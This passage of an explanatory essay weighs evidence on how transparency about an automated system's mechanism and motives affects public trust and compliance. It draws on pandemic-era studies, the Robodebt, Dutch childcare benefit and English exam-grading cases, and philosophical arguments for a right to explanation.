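None of the company's checks on its system came close to making up for the use of race. When all the factors varied, none of the checks had a statistically significant effect. So for a company with something to hide, a truthful mechanistic explanation could matter more than anything it says about itself, although it would lower acceptance.

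People seem to object to an irrelevant factor even when it reveals no ill will. The reaction to race could be a reaction to motive, since people may suspect prejudice in any company that uses it. But using the day of the week still led to a 23-point drop, and it is hard to see what sinister motive a company could have for that. This supports mechanistic explanation in its own right. The housing claimant, for example, might reasonably object to losing points for a late form even if the agency meant well.

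Another of the surveys described the same kinds of decision but with a human making them. Participants penalised the use of race by 40 points when a person decided and 42 when an algorithm did. The hiring experiments, by contrast, found less outrage at biased algorithms, but legitimacy and outrage don't necessarily change together.

The weak results for audits and oversight are better evidence that people aren't impressed by the mere existence of a check than that they don't care about an institution's good faith. Participants read that an external firm audited decisions for bias every year, but not what it had found. Some also read in the same description that the decision had used the person's race, which must have made the audit look useless. The claimant would learn much more from the welfare agency's published error rates.

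A right of appeal was the only check that clearly helped. Decisions with bad outcomes scored −4.1 on average without any checks and 17.9 with a right of appeal, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the scores come from separate surveys. Appeals made no significant difference to decisions with good outcomes. An appeal mainly gives people some control, and being able to adjust a forecast similarly made people more willing to use an imperfect model. Offering appeals may also be evidence of a company's motives, because a company that expected to lose most appeals would be reluctant to offer them.

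In some settings, people care whether a human has the final say. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, found that respondents tended to regard budget decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. But they rated politicians choosing among an AI's suggestions about as highly as politicians deciding alone, both for how they decided and for what they achieved.

### Why the rankings disagree

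How important a feature appears depends on how far the researchers vary it, so comparing the numbers across all these studies can't show which feature matters most.

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports two experiments in which over 3,000 Germans repeatedly chose between two versions of an algorithm, or no algorithm. In the first experiment, the algorithm predicted burglaries. The versions differed in how many of every 100 burglaries they predicted (5, 10 or 15), how transparent they were, whether anyone had consulted the people affected, and what they cost each household. In the transparent versions, either the police understood in general how the algorithm worked or independent experts had tested it thoroughly. People valued these two forms of transparency about equally.

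On average, people valued letting the police understand the algorithm as much as predicting another 4.5 burglaries in every 100. The researchers concluded that effectiveness dominated people's choices, which was true over the range they offered. Each extra burglary predicted was worth about 0.15 on their scale of preference, so going from 5 to 15 was worth 1.5, compared with about 0.7 for transparency. If the algorithms had varied only from 5 to 8, the difference in effectiveness would have been worth 0.45, and transparency would have looked more important even though people's preferences were the same.

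The second experiment added an algorithm that predicted skin cancer, and showed some people success rates of 85, 90 or 95 per cent. These people valued transparency as much as a gain of more than 6 percentage points in effectiveness, so on average they would choose transparency over an improvement from 85 to 90 per cent, which would reduce missed cancers by a third. The researchers describe people as ready to give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness, though some people might not consider a gain of this size small.

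This also explains how reliability could matter so little in Singapore. Even the least reliable company in the study had technology that worked in standard environments, which is all most people need. If some companies had made products that failed every other day, reliability would surely have counted for more than 3 per cent of the difference. The low weight is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a benefits system that made frequent mistakes.

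Comparisons are even harder when only one of the features was varied in an experiment. In *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022) asked the 2,661 people from the skin cancer and burglary study how much they supported using such algorithms in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. People shown algorithms with success rates of around 90 per cent were only about 0.03 more supportive than those shown rates of around 10 per cent. Complete trust in the relevant institutions, compared with no trust, was associated with an increase in support of 0.11 for policing and 0.15 for skin cancer. Wenzelburger and colleagues concluded that an algorithm's social context shapes acceptance much more than its performance does.

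Trust in the police or in hospitals presumably includes beliefs about what they are trying to do, so the finding is relevant to motives. The data are compatible with trust mattering a great deal, but they don't show that it matters more than whether the algorithm works. Very few people differ by the full range of trust. A more typical difference, one standard deviation, is 0.23 for policing and 0.20 for skin cancer. Multiplying these by the figures for trust gives differences in support of 0.025 and 0.03, about the same as the effect of performance. The researchers also assigned performance at random but only measured trust, so the link between trust and support has the same weakness as the correlations in Tyler's California survey.

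In the same survey, performance mattered most when people compared algorithms side by side, but hardly mattered when they gave a general opinion. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest that people giving a general opinion had no way of knowing what counted as a good success rate. A comparison provides that standard. A refused claimant has nothing to compare, so his reaction may depend more on things he can judge without a standard, such as whether he already trusts the agency. Motives would then matter more than mechanisms in practice, even if he would give mechanisms more weight when choosing between two agencies.

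A welfare agency could get a more useful answer by testing messages it might really send. It could give everyone the same refusal, then vary separately whether the letter included the list of factors and whether it included the evidence of interest (the fixed-fee contract and published audit). Adding the statement of purpose to some letters would show whether the evidence had more effect than a stated good intention. The results would still depend on the particular list and audit, but those are the ones the agency has to decide whether to publish.

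Such a trial would need many more people than most of these studies had. About 800 would again be enough to measure the effects of the list and the evidence separately. But the agency would also want to know whether the list had a larger effect on claimants who had seen the evidence, just as explanations had a larger effect for benevolent companies in Singapore. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the list's effect with the evidence and its effect without it would take about 3,100 people. With 124 students, Langer and colleagues could reliably have detected only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. Their finding of no significant interaction therefore leaves almost entirely open whether good reasons make a mechanism easier to accept.

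## What did the pandemic show about trust in authorities and compliance?

In 2020, governments ordered people to stay at home, close their businesses and keep away from their relatives. Few people could check the epidemiological models behind these rules, so the pandemic tested, on a huge scale, whether people will comply with decisions they can't evaluate. People with more trust in the authorities generally complied more, but the differences in behaviour were often modest. The main studies also did not measure what people thought the authorities' motives were. Experiments with vaccine messages found that openness can raise trust while lowering vaccine acceptance.

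### Duty and movement

Procedural justice researchers expect people to obey legitimate authorities partly out of a sense of duty. Murphy, Williamson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Why people comply with COVID-19 social distancing restrictions*, a survey of 1,595 Australians early in the pandemic. A substantial number admitted they had not fully complied with the lockdown. Self-interest and health worries both predicted compliance, but a sense of duty to support the authorities predicted it best.

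However, the same people reported both their sense of duty and their behaviour, and someone who is staying at home has good reason to say that everyone should. Questions about duty can also measure opinions about the rules themselves. A later Australian survey, *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply*, asked how far it was everybody's duty to support the government and police by avoiding nine restricted activities. A person who thought these activities spread the virus might strongly agree despite having a low opinion of the police.

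In that survey, trust in state and territory governments was more closely related to perceived effectiveness (a standardised weight of 0.45) than to the perceived fairness of the police (0.16). One of the four trust questions was about the government's ability to handle the pandemic, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, people may trust a government because it seems to be succeeding, without thinking much about its motives.

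Phone data can track people's movements without relying on their own accounts of how well they behaved. *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) used Google's records of movement in 233 regions of 19 European countries. It measured trust with a 2016 survey that asked people how much they trusted their country's politicians, so the answers couldn't reflect how governments had handled the virus. It compared how much movement fell in more and less trusting regions after lockdowns began in mid-March.

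Before the lockdowns, high-trust and low-trust regions hardly differed. Once the lockdowns began, people in high-trust regions cut their visits to shops and places of recreation more, and the gap was wider where the rules were stricter. There was no clear gap in visits to grocery stores and pharmacies, which most lockdowns still allowed. This is roughly what we would expect if trust made people more willing to follow rules.

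The gap was small, though. An increase in trust of one standard deviation went with 1.8 to 2.6 per cent less movement, or at most about one percentage point of the level before the pandemic. In the same data, tightening the rules by two points on a 100-point index of strictness was associated with at least as large a fall, about one percentage point. Small daily differences can still matter in an epidemic. Bargain and Aminjonov roughly estimated that this much extra trust would have meant 4,435 fewer deaths by 15 April, when Europe had recorded around 90,000.

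Trust may not have caused even this small gap. The analysis controlled for unemployment and population density, but not for how many people could do their jobs from home. If high-trust regions had more office workers, movement there would have fallen further after lockdown regardless of how much people trusted politicians.

### Comparing countries

The largest comparison covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) adjusted each country's infection rate for factors such as income, altitude and season, then looked for what could explain the remaining differences. Trust had a meaningful relationship with infections, while official scores for pandemic preparedness did not.

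| Type of trust | Variation in infections explained | Estimated fall in global infections if every country had at least Denmark's level |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 7.4% | 12.9% (5.7 to 17.8) |
| Trust in other people | 16.5% | 40.3% (24.3 to 51.4) |

The last column assumes that trust causes the difference, which the study could not establish. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, so the figure for trust in government may include the effects of factors correlated with it. For example, people trust one another less in countries with more corruption and inequality. About 61 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

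The larger figure for trust in other people counts against the view that a government's motives matter most. Keeping away from others does more good if they do the same, so people who expect their neighbours to break the rules may see little point in following them. A government can't change that expectation much by being open about itself.

The study's measure of corruption is closer to a measure of motives, because it concerns whether officials use their positions for private gain. Less corrupt countries had fewer infections, larger reductions in movement and, among richer countries, higher vaccination rates. Both kinds of trust were also linked to vaccination, but Bollyky and colleagues report a link with movement only for corruption. This suggests that a government's record on corruption may predict some behaviour better than its citizens' stated trust does. But corrupt governments also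 tend to run public services badly, so people in those countries may have had less help to stay at home as well as less faith in the officials telling them to.

Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, re-examined the question for a smaller group of mainly advanced countries, using deaths instead of infections. Trust in government and trust between individuals were both associated with fewer deaths. Casey found little sign that authoritarian governments had done better than high-trust societies, as some had suggested they would. The best models explained nearly half of the differences in deaths, but these findings too were correlations between countries that differ in many other ways.

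### The Cummings affair

A British scandal offers better evidence of cause and effect. On 22 May 2020, two newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior adviser, had broken lockdown rules by travelling 420 km to a family estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Other officials caught breaking the rules had quickly apologised and resigned, but Cummings did neither, and the government defended him.

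People learned something from the news about whether those in charge thought the rules applied to everyone, but nothing about how the virus spread or how scientists had arrived at the rules. If people cared only about the scientific case for lockdown, the news should have made little difference to them.

Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people between 24 April and 11 June. In England, confidence in the government's ability to handle the pandemic started to fall on the day of the reports about Cummings, and fell fastest three days later, when he made a televised statement. There was no similar drop in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own governments. People also didn't lose confidence in the health service or in their access to food and medicine, so the fall wasn't part of a general loss of confidence.

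These comparisons make it likely that the affair caused the fall. The survey question was about handling the pandemic, which has more to do with competence than honesty. So a scandal about integrity seems to have also damaged people's opinion of the government's ability, or at least changed how they answered questions about it.

The evidence about behaviour is weaker. People in England were already following the rules less closely than people in Scotland and Wales before 22 May, and the gap grew over the next three weeks. But the UK government had announced on 10 May that England would begin to reopen, while Scotland and Wales kept their restrictions. People in England may have relaxed because the government had told them the worst was over.

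The affair was one of several possible reasons for the longer decline in confidence. The Independent's *Public trust in UK government coronavirus response sinking, study finds* reported that the share of people with no confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic rose from 6 per cent in March to 27 per cent later in the year. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Significant rise of ‘no confidence’ in government’s handling of COVID-19*, Fancourt suggested that perceived mismanagement and high case numbers could be to blame. One expert told the Science Media Centre that trust had already been lower in England and that the affair might have been a "last straw".

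The letter by Fancourt and colleagues later became evidence in the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. In its November 2025 report on political decision-making, the inquiry concluded that rule-breaking by ministers and advisers had undermined public confidence. That conclusion is credible, but it isn't a separate measurement of how many people broke the rules as a result.

### What these studies mean by trust

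None of the main studies asked people directly what they thought the authorities were trying to achieve.

| Study | What people were rating | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Their duty to support the authorities | Perceived legitimacy |
| Bargain and Aminjonov | Trust in the country's politicians | General trust |
| Bollyky and colleagues | Confidence in government, and whether most people can be trusted | General trust |
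| Fancourt and colleagues | Confidence in the government to handle the pandemic | Trust in performance |

Someone who trusts politicians probably thinks better of their motives, but may also think they are competent or support the party in power. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* found, across many countries, that trust in public health institutions predicted compliance better than trust in national leaders did. The paper's hypothesis was based on ability, since experts run these institutions and political leaders usually lack medical knowledge. But the result would also fit a belief that politicians want votes while doctors want people to be well, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

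People can also trust one authority and not another. Ayalon (2021), in *Trust and Compliance with COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors during the Pandemic*, surveyed 376 Israelis during the second lockdown. The largest group, 178 people, had little trust in the government but a lot in science and their own doctors. A single score for "trust in authorities" would hide that difference. These people might well have followed a rule they believed came from scientists while resenting the ministers who announced it.

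Trust is one of several possible explanations for compliance. *Moral, self-interested, and social motivation each predict compliance with social distancing rules* found that concern for others, concern for oneself and social pressure each predicted compliance. *Social distancing in America* started from the expectation that people would comply less as the personal burden grew and more as they saw the virus as a greater threat. An hourly worker might fully trust the health minister's motives and still have to go out to earn the rent.

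Trust can even make people less careful, depending on what the authority tells them. Bargain and Aminjonov cite American studies from early 2020 in which Democrats kept more distance than Republicans, although the president was a Republican whose directives Democrats tended not to follow. In *How confidence in health care systems affects mobility and compliance*, Chan, Brumpton and colleagues (2020) looked at 621 European regions and found that people with less confidence in their health care system were quicker to stay at home at first, but their caution also faded sooner. Avoiding infection is sensible if you doubt that a hospital could save you. The usefulness of high trust therefore depends on the advice that comes with it, and a government that plays down a danger may do the most harm to the people who believe it.

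### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

The survey researchers aim to explain compliance, and often to increase it. An experiment on vaccines shows why this focus on compliance can be a mistake. Health authorities had to decide how much to say about side effects and limited effectiveness, knowing that the information might discourage people from getting vaccinated. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, tested the effects of this choice on more than 13,000 people, about half of them American and half Danish. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that fit.

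Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes a study in which some participants read vague, reassuring messages and others read messages that openly described a vaccine's good, neutral or bad features. Open messages about good or neutral features increased support for the vaccine. Open messages about bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. The vague messages were no better at persuading people to accept the vaccine, and they led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

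These messages described a vaccine's performance, but admitting its faults may also have signalled that the authority cared about more than getting people vaccinated, because an authority with only that goal would prefer to keep quiet about them. Petersen explains the result in a similar way. Politicians want to end a pandemic quickly, so they have a reason to tone down bad news, and people who get a vague message may suspect that somebody is misleading them.

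Some of the people who became hesitant when authorities admitted the vaccine's drawbacks had learned something true that was relevant to their decision. Their hesitancy makes the admission a failure only if the goal was acceptance. Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based" and argues that authorities can still talk to these people about why the vaccine may be worth having. Whether declining was a good decision depends on how serious the drawback was compared with the disease. Similarly, if the housing agency admits that its system often refuses claimants who qualify, more of them will probably appeal, and many of them will be right to.

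A dishonest authority could exploit the finding by admitting a small fault to gain trust while hiding a large one. The experiment also measured reactions to messages about a vaccine, so it is a reasonable prediction, but only a prediction, that openness preserves trust until the next crisis. The experiment does undermine the usual excuse for vagueness, though. An authority with a flawed vaccine can't honestly send the message that worked best, which described only good features. It can either admit the flaw or be vague, and being vague didn't win acceptance either.

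People who were already sceptical give a similar account. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 91 per cent blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61 per cent felt that key information was missing, such as the vaccine's harms or the size of its benefits. People are not always good at explaining their own attitudes, and they may favour reasons that sound respectable, such as a lack of information. Still, their complaints are about content as well as motive, which suggests that good intentions alone would not have satisfied everyone.

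Better information may not change many minds, though. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reports two experiments in which purely informational messages had limited effects on whether people intended to get vaccinated. It also notes that some people call for transparency simply as an ethical duty, which doesn't depend on such effects.

An authority that sounds open about doubts can still lose trust. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to suggest that a link between vaccines and autism was an open question, although a large body of research has found none. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of message. The experiment involved 2,989 American adults, according to LISAvienna, a life-science agency in Vienna. People who read the uncertain wording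 were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. They also became more sympathetic to tactics typical of science denial, such as quoting studies selectively and demanding impossible standards of proof.

Expressing doubt lowered trust here, although admitting a drawback had raised it in the 2021 experiments. Cornelia Betsch, one of the researchers, told the University of Erfurt that what matters is whether a message about uncertainty is consistent with the evidence. That is the right standard for an agency, but it may not explain the participants' reaction, since most of them could hardly have checked the evidence. They may have noticed that the agency was contradicting its earlier advice, or suspected a political reason for the change.

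### Who runs the app, and where it stores the data

The pandemic's closest equivalent to an automated decision was the contact-tracing app, which told people they had been near someone infected and should stay at home. Phones with the app exchange random codes by Bluetooth when they are close together. In a centralised design, an infected person's phone sends the codes it collected to a server, and the health authority works out whom to warn. In a decentralised design, the infected person's phone publishes only its own codes, and every other phone checks privately for a match. Apple and Google built support for the decentralised design into their phones.

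Experts argued fiercely about these designs in spring 2020, but the public seems to have cared at least as much about who was in charge. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann et al., 2020) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US. About three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install an app. The main obstacles were lack of trust in the government and worries about privacy and security, which partly concern the mechanism. Most respondents did not yet have a national app available, so they were predicting their own behaviour, and actual use later fell well short of three-quarters.

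Horvath, Banducci and James (2020) came closer to a direct comparison in *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*. They asked people in the UK to choose between pairs of apps with different features. On the whole, participants preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service to a decentralised one, although privacy experts generally recommended decentralisation. Reminding some participants about data breaches made no significant difference. Horvath and colleagues suggest that trust in the health service offset privacy concerns. But the centralised option carried the health service's name, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have felt about the same design run by the police or a private company.

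Singapore's government assured people that it would use data from its app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. The app's technical description was public and accurate. Phones stored encrypted records for 25 days, and users uploaded them only if the health ministry asked. But in January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes.

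A user who had read the full technical description would still have been wrong about what the state could do with the data. The assurance about purpose was no more reliable, because no law backed it. But the mechanism also mattered. Under the design that Apple and Google supported, the police could have learned very little from the codes stored on a phone about whom its owner had met, whatever the government later decided.

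## What does each kind of transparency do for people facing a wrong decision?

People facing a wrong decision need to find the mistake, prove it and get it corrected, so transparency that only makes them more willing to accept the decision doesn't help them. Knowing how the system works can help them find and prove the mistake. Knowing its purpose and justification helps more when the system does what its designers intended and the intention is the problem. But four public systems from England, Australia and the Netherlands suggest that neither kind of transparency achieves much unless somebody has the power to overturn the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether institutions owe people an explanation regardless of its effects.

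### Four abandoned systems

| System | What outsiders could learn about the mechanism | What they could learn about the motive | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades, 2020 | An outline beforehand, a full technical report on results day | The aim of keeping grades in line with earlier years, stated beforehand | Public protest, within days |
| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Little from the letters, but the basic method was public by early 2017 | Expected savings at the start, internal legal doubts only years later | A court case |
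| Dutch childcare benefit checks, 2010s | Almost nothing until journalists and official inquiries investigated | The aim of fighting fraud at the time, the financial pressure behind it later | Parents' campaigns, press reports and a change in case law |
| Amsterdam's welfare model, 2023 | The design and bias tests, before the pilot | The aim of fairer checks, discussed with benefit recipients before the pilot | Poor results in the pilot |

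These systems are well documented because they failed, so they can't show how much transparency helps on average. If an early explanation had led an agency to fix an error quietly, there would have been no scandal to investigate. The cases are more useful for showing what people could and couldn't do with the information they had.

### England's exam grades

When the government cancelled exams in March 2020, it wanted students to get the grades they would probably have achieved. Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the exams regulator, Ofqual, set aside the predicted grades and used a model instead. The model calculated a set of grades from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned them in order of rank. If the model gave a class only one top grade, the student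 ranked second couldn't get one, however good that student was.

Ofqual was fairly open about its aim. A week before the A-level results, Ofqual (2020) told the chair of Parliament's education committee that national results would be similar to the previous year's, because the education secretary had directed it to maintain standards as far as possible. It had chosen leniency where it had a choice. Ofqual published the details of the mechanism on A-level results day, 13 August, in a technical report of more than 300 pages, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*.

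The process had lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Four days after the results, following protests and a similar reversal in Scotland, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Students got the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

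A patient student could have learned from the report why a grade had fallen, but done little about it. Students couldn't challenge their teachers' rankings, and only schools could appeal against the calculated grades, and only on narrow grounds. The report also came too late for anyone to improve the model. In the spring, the Royal Statistical Society had offered two statisticians for Ofqual's advisory group, but they didn't join because of the terms of a non-disclosure agreement. Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reported that even after Ofqual published its report, the society's Sharon Witherspoon complained of a "lack of transparency around the process".

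*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading models in all four UK countries, found that the teams behind them had acted honestly, so bad motives don't seem to have been the problem. Many students didn't think that keeping national standards steady justified marking someone down because of their school's past results. But the reversal also gave many students better grades, so they had reason to want it whatever they thought of the explanation.

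### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for benefit overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the system spread the total evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system would calculate their benefits as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing, and could demand money they didn't owe. People then had to prove the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

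The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and omitted the number of a dedicated helpline. By then, journalists and campaigners had worked out and publicised the averaging method. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, notes that knowing this general method allowed people to correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. This is a clear success for mechanistic explanation, and the explanation was very short.

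However, the scheme continued for nearly three more years. Some people won challenges to their debts before a tribunal, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. In a later class action, the court said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

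In 2023, a royal commission revealed that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that debts could not lawfully be based on averaging unless the law changed. The proposal that went to cabinet left this out. Someone who understood the method could show that their own debt was wrong, but they would have needed internal documents to prove that officials had known of the legal problem from the start. If the advice had been public in 2015, the scheme might never have begun.

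### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, in many cases as suspected fraudsters. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to officials for checking. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, a practice the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, officials who checked an application could not see why its score was high. Parents often couldn't find out which document was missing or what they had supposedly done, and some who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out.

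Parents needed a mechanistic explanation, but it would not have been enough. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so before then a parent who knew exactly what had gone wrong could still lose an appeal. The rule itself was unjust, and pointing out an error in the data could not correct it.

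A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020 and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. Investigations had shown that the authority expected its fraud work to recover enough to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to keep demanding repayment. If parents had known this, they might have suspected sooner that the problem went beyond their own paperwork.

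SyRI, which is easy to confuse with this affair, was a separate Dutch system that combined government databases to look for fraud. In *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) use it as an example of a system that people contested even though the government could have explained how it selected people. They think the public accepted the aim of detecting fraud but objected to treating anybody as a potential suspect. That may be true, but the case is weak evidence that an explanation would have failed. The government never published SyRI's risk model, and a court in The Hague ruled against the system in 2020 partly because nobody could verify how it worked.

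### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for investigation using 15 factors, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and tested it for bias. When an early version wrongly flagged too many migrants, the developers adjusted the training data. They hoped the model would be fairer than the caseworkers who normally chose whom to investigate.

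The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members objected to the model's purpose. They thought most mistakes on applications were honest and that the city shouldn't start by looking for suspects among people who needed help. Reducing the bias didn't answer this objection, because even an unbiased model would have treated applicants as potential cheats.

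The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, so the city dropped it. Because the city had been open about its purpose, the people affected could object in time, but they had no veto. The city couldn't tell from the list of factors which groups would suffer from the model's errors in practice, and found out only by counting those errors.

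### Legitimacy whether or not people believe in it

Hundreds of thousands of Australians paid their Robodebt demands, but that didn't make the demands lawful. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) similarly distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which is whether people perceive an institution's power as legitimate, from normative legitimacy, which is whether that power is morally permissible. The surveys and experiments on acceptance can measure only descriptive legitimacy.

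Public belief about an institution can differ widely from how it actually behaves. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people regarded Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct became public. They expect public judgement to be even less reliable for automated decisions, because computers seem objective, companies keep their systems secret, and people stop questioning systems they rely on every day. They still think public belief is worth studying, since institutions that lose support may have to change.

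If legitimacy is a moral matter, an institution may owe people an explanation even if it makes them no more willing, or less willing, to accept a decision. Three philosophical arguments are meant to show that institutions owe such explanations, and they would require different things of institutions.

### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh begins with people who can't stand up for themselves because they don't understand the rules. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to evaluate its teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh calls the ability they lacked informed self-advocacy. It includes having a say in what the rules are, planning one's life around them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. People have a strong interest in this ability when they can't avoid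 an institution that has power over them. Vredenburgh argues that this interest grounds a right, as long as protecting it isn't too burdensome.

The right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends covers two kinds. A causal explanation shows what people generally have to do to get the result they want, and a normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. The right therefore requires both mechanism and justification, but a simplified description of the rules is usually enough to explain the mechanism, without any analysis of a model's code or internals. Vredenburgh would also give people free expert advisers, like the caseworkers who once helped welfare claimants understand a refusal.

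Kyle Behm's case shows why people need the justification too. Several employers that used personality tests rejected Behm for low-skilled jobs, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they can't easily judge whether using a test result is fair unless they know why the employer thinks it is relevant to the job. The housing claimant has the same problem with the 15 points for a late form.

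Vredenburgh doesn't think people usually need to know a decision-maker's actual motives. Knowing the general method was enough to correct individual Robodebt demands. American discrimination law can also require an employer to justify a practice when its decisions show a suspicious pattern. A justification may be a pretence, but a claimant can attack a bad reason without knowing whether the agency believes it. The argument is less convincing for Robodebt as a whole, because the government kept the scheme going after people had exposed its method.

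### The argument from trust

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2022) start from consent. When people agree to let a company use their data, neither side can fully predict what the company's algorithms will do with the data. The consent is therefore incomplete, and the company makes up for this by asking people to trust it. Being ready to explain itself afterwards is evidence that it deserves that trust.

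They derive two rights from this. People harmed by an algorithm have a right to a remedial explanation, because they need to know who is responsible and what to put right, and because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened. Everyone whose data the company uses has a right to an updating explanation, so they can decide whether to keep trusting it.

Kim and Routledge show how a remedial explanation could work for a simple scoring model, which multiplies each fact about a person by a weight and adds up the results:

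score = (weight 1 × fact 1) + (weight 2 × fact 2) + …

The company could tell everyone which factors have the largest weights, and tell each person which factors most affected their own score. These factors can differ. The length of someone's credit history may have only a moderate weight, but it could still decide the case of a person who got their first credit card last month. The housing claimant's list of factors is the second kind of explanation.

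In this argument, Kim and Routledge call mainly for an explanation of the mechanism, including what happens to people's data, and only incidentally for a justification. Of the three arguments, it is the closest to motive transparency, since the explanation is supposed to show a company's commitment to following the rules. They don't require the company to care about its customers, which they think is usually too much to expect in business. They concede that the right loses much of its basis where consent isn't necessary. A welfare agency doesn't normally need a claimant's consent to check a claim, so their argument would do little for the people in any of the four public cases.

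### The argument from power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern others must use their power for good ends, in the right way and with the right to do so, and that the last two are impossible in secret. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables at random, keeps no record of their names and gives them no proof of their position. If one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether they are a constable or a busybody. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

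On this view, institutions owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, not just to the person affected. Any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out what rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats similar people alike, and who authorised it. This information is mostly about mechanism, but it covers the institution's procedures as much as the model's workings, and Lazar doesn't think citizens need the technical details. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly calls for a public framework with reasons that ordinary people can understand, rather than a mechanistic explanation of every output.

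For Lazar, justifying a decision isn't enough, because a benevolent dictator could justify every decision and still have no right to rule. When officials act in the public's name, the public should also know the reasons they act on, including the value judgements built into a system's design, though officials don't have to reveal their private motivations. On this view, people are owed an account of both how the system works and the reasons behind it, whether or not those reasons are good. By this standard, hiding the legal advice on Robodebt was wrong even apart from the false debts.

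Lazar also appeals to motives in answering the objection that most people would choose a medical treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better, so we shouldn't insist on explanations elsewhere. Lazar answers that researchers can test treatments in trials, that patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients want the same thing. These conditions often don't hold for algorithms that governments and companies use on people. The reply implies that an institution could justify some opacity about its mechanism with good evidence about its results and its interests. The housing agency's audit and fixed-fee contract would provide roughly that evidence.

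### Arguments against a general right

Some philosophers think that accuracy is what matters. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises their case. They argue that requiring a system people can understand will harm people if an opaque one makes fewer mistakes, and that auditors can detect bias from a system's results without knowing how it works. Amsterdam's pilot supports the point about bias.

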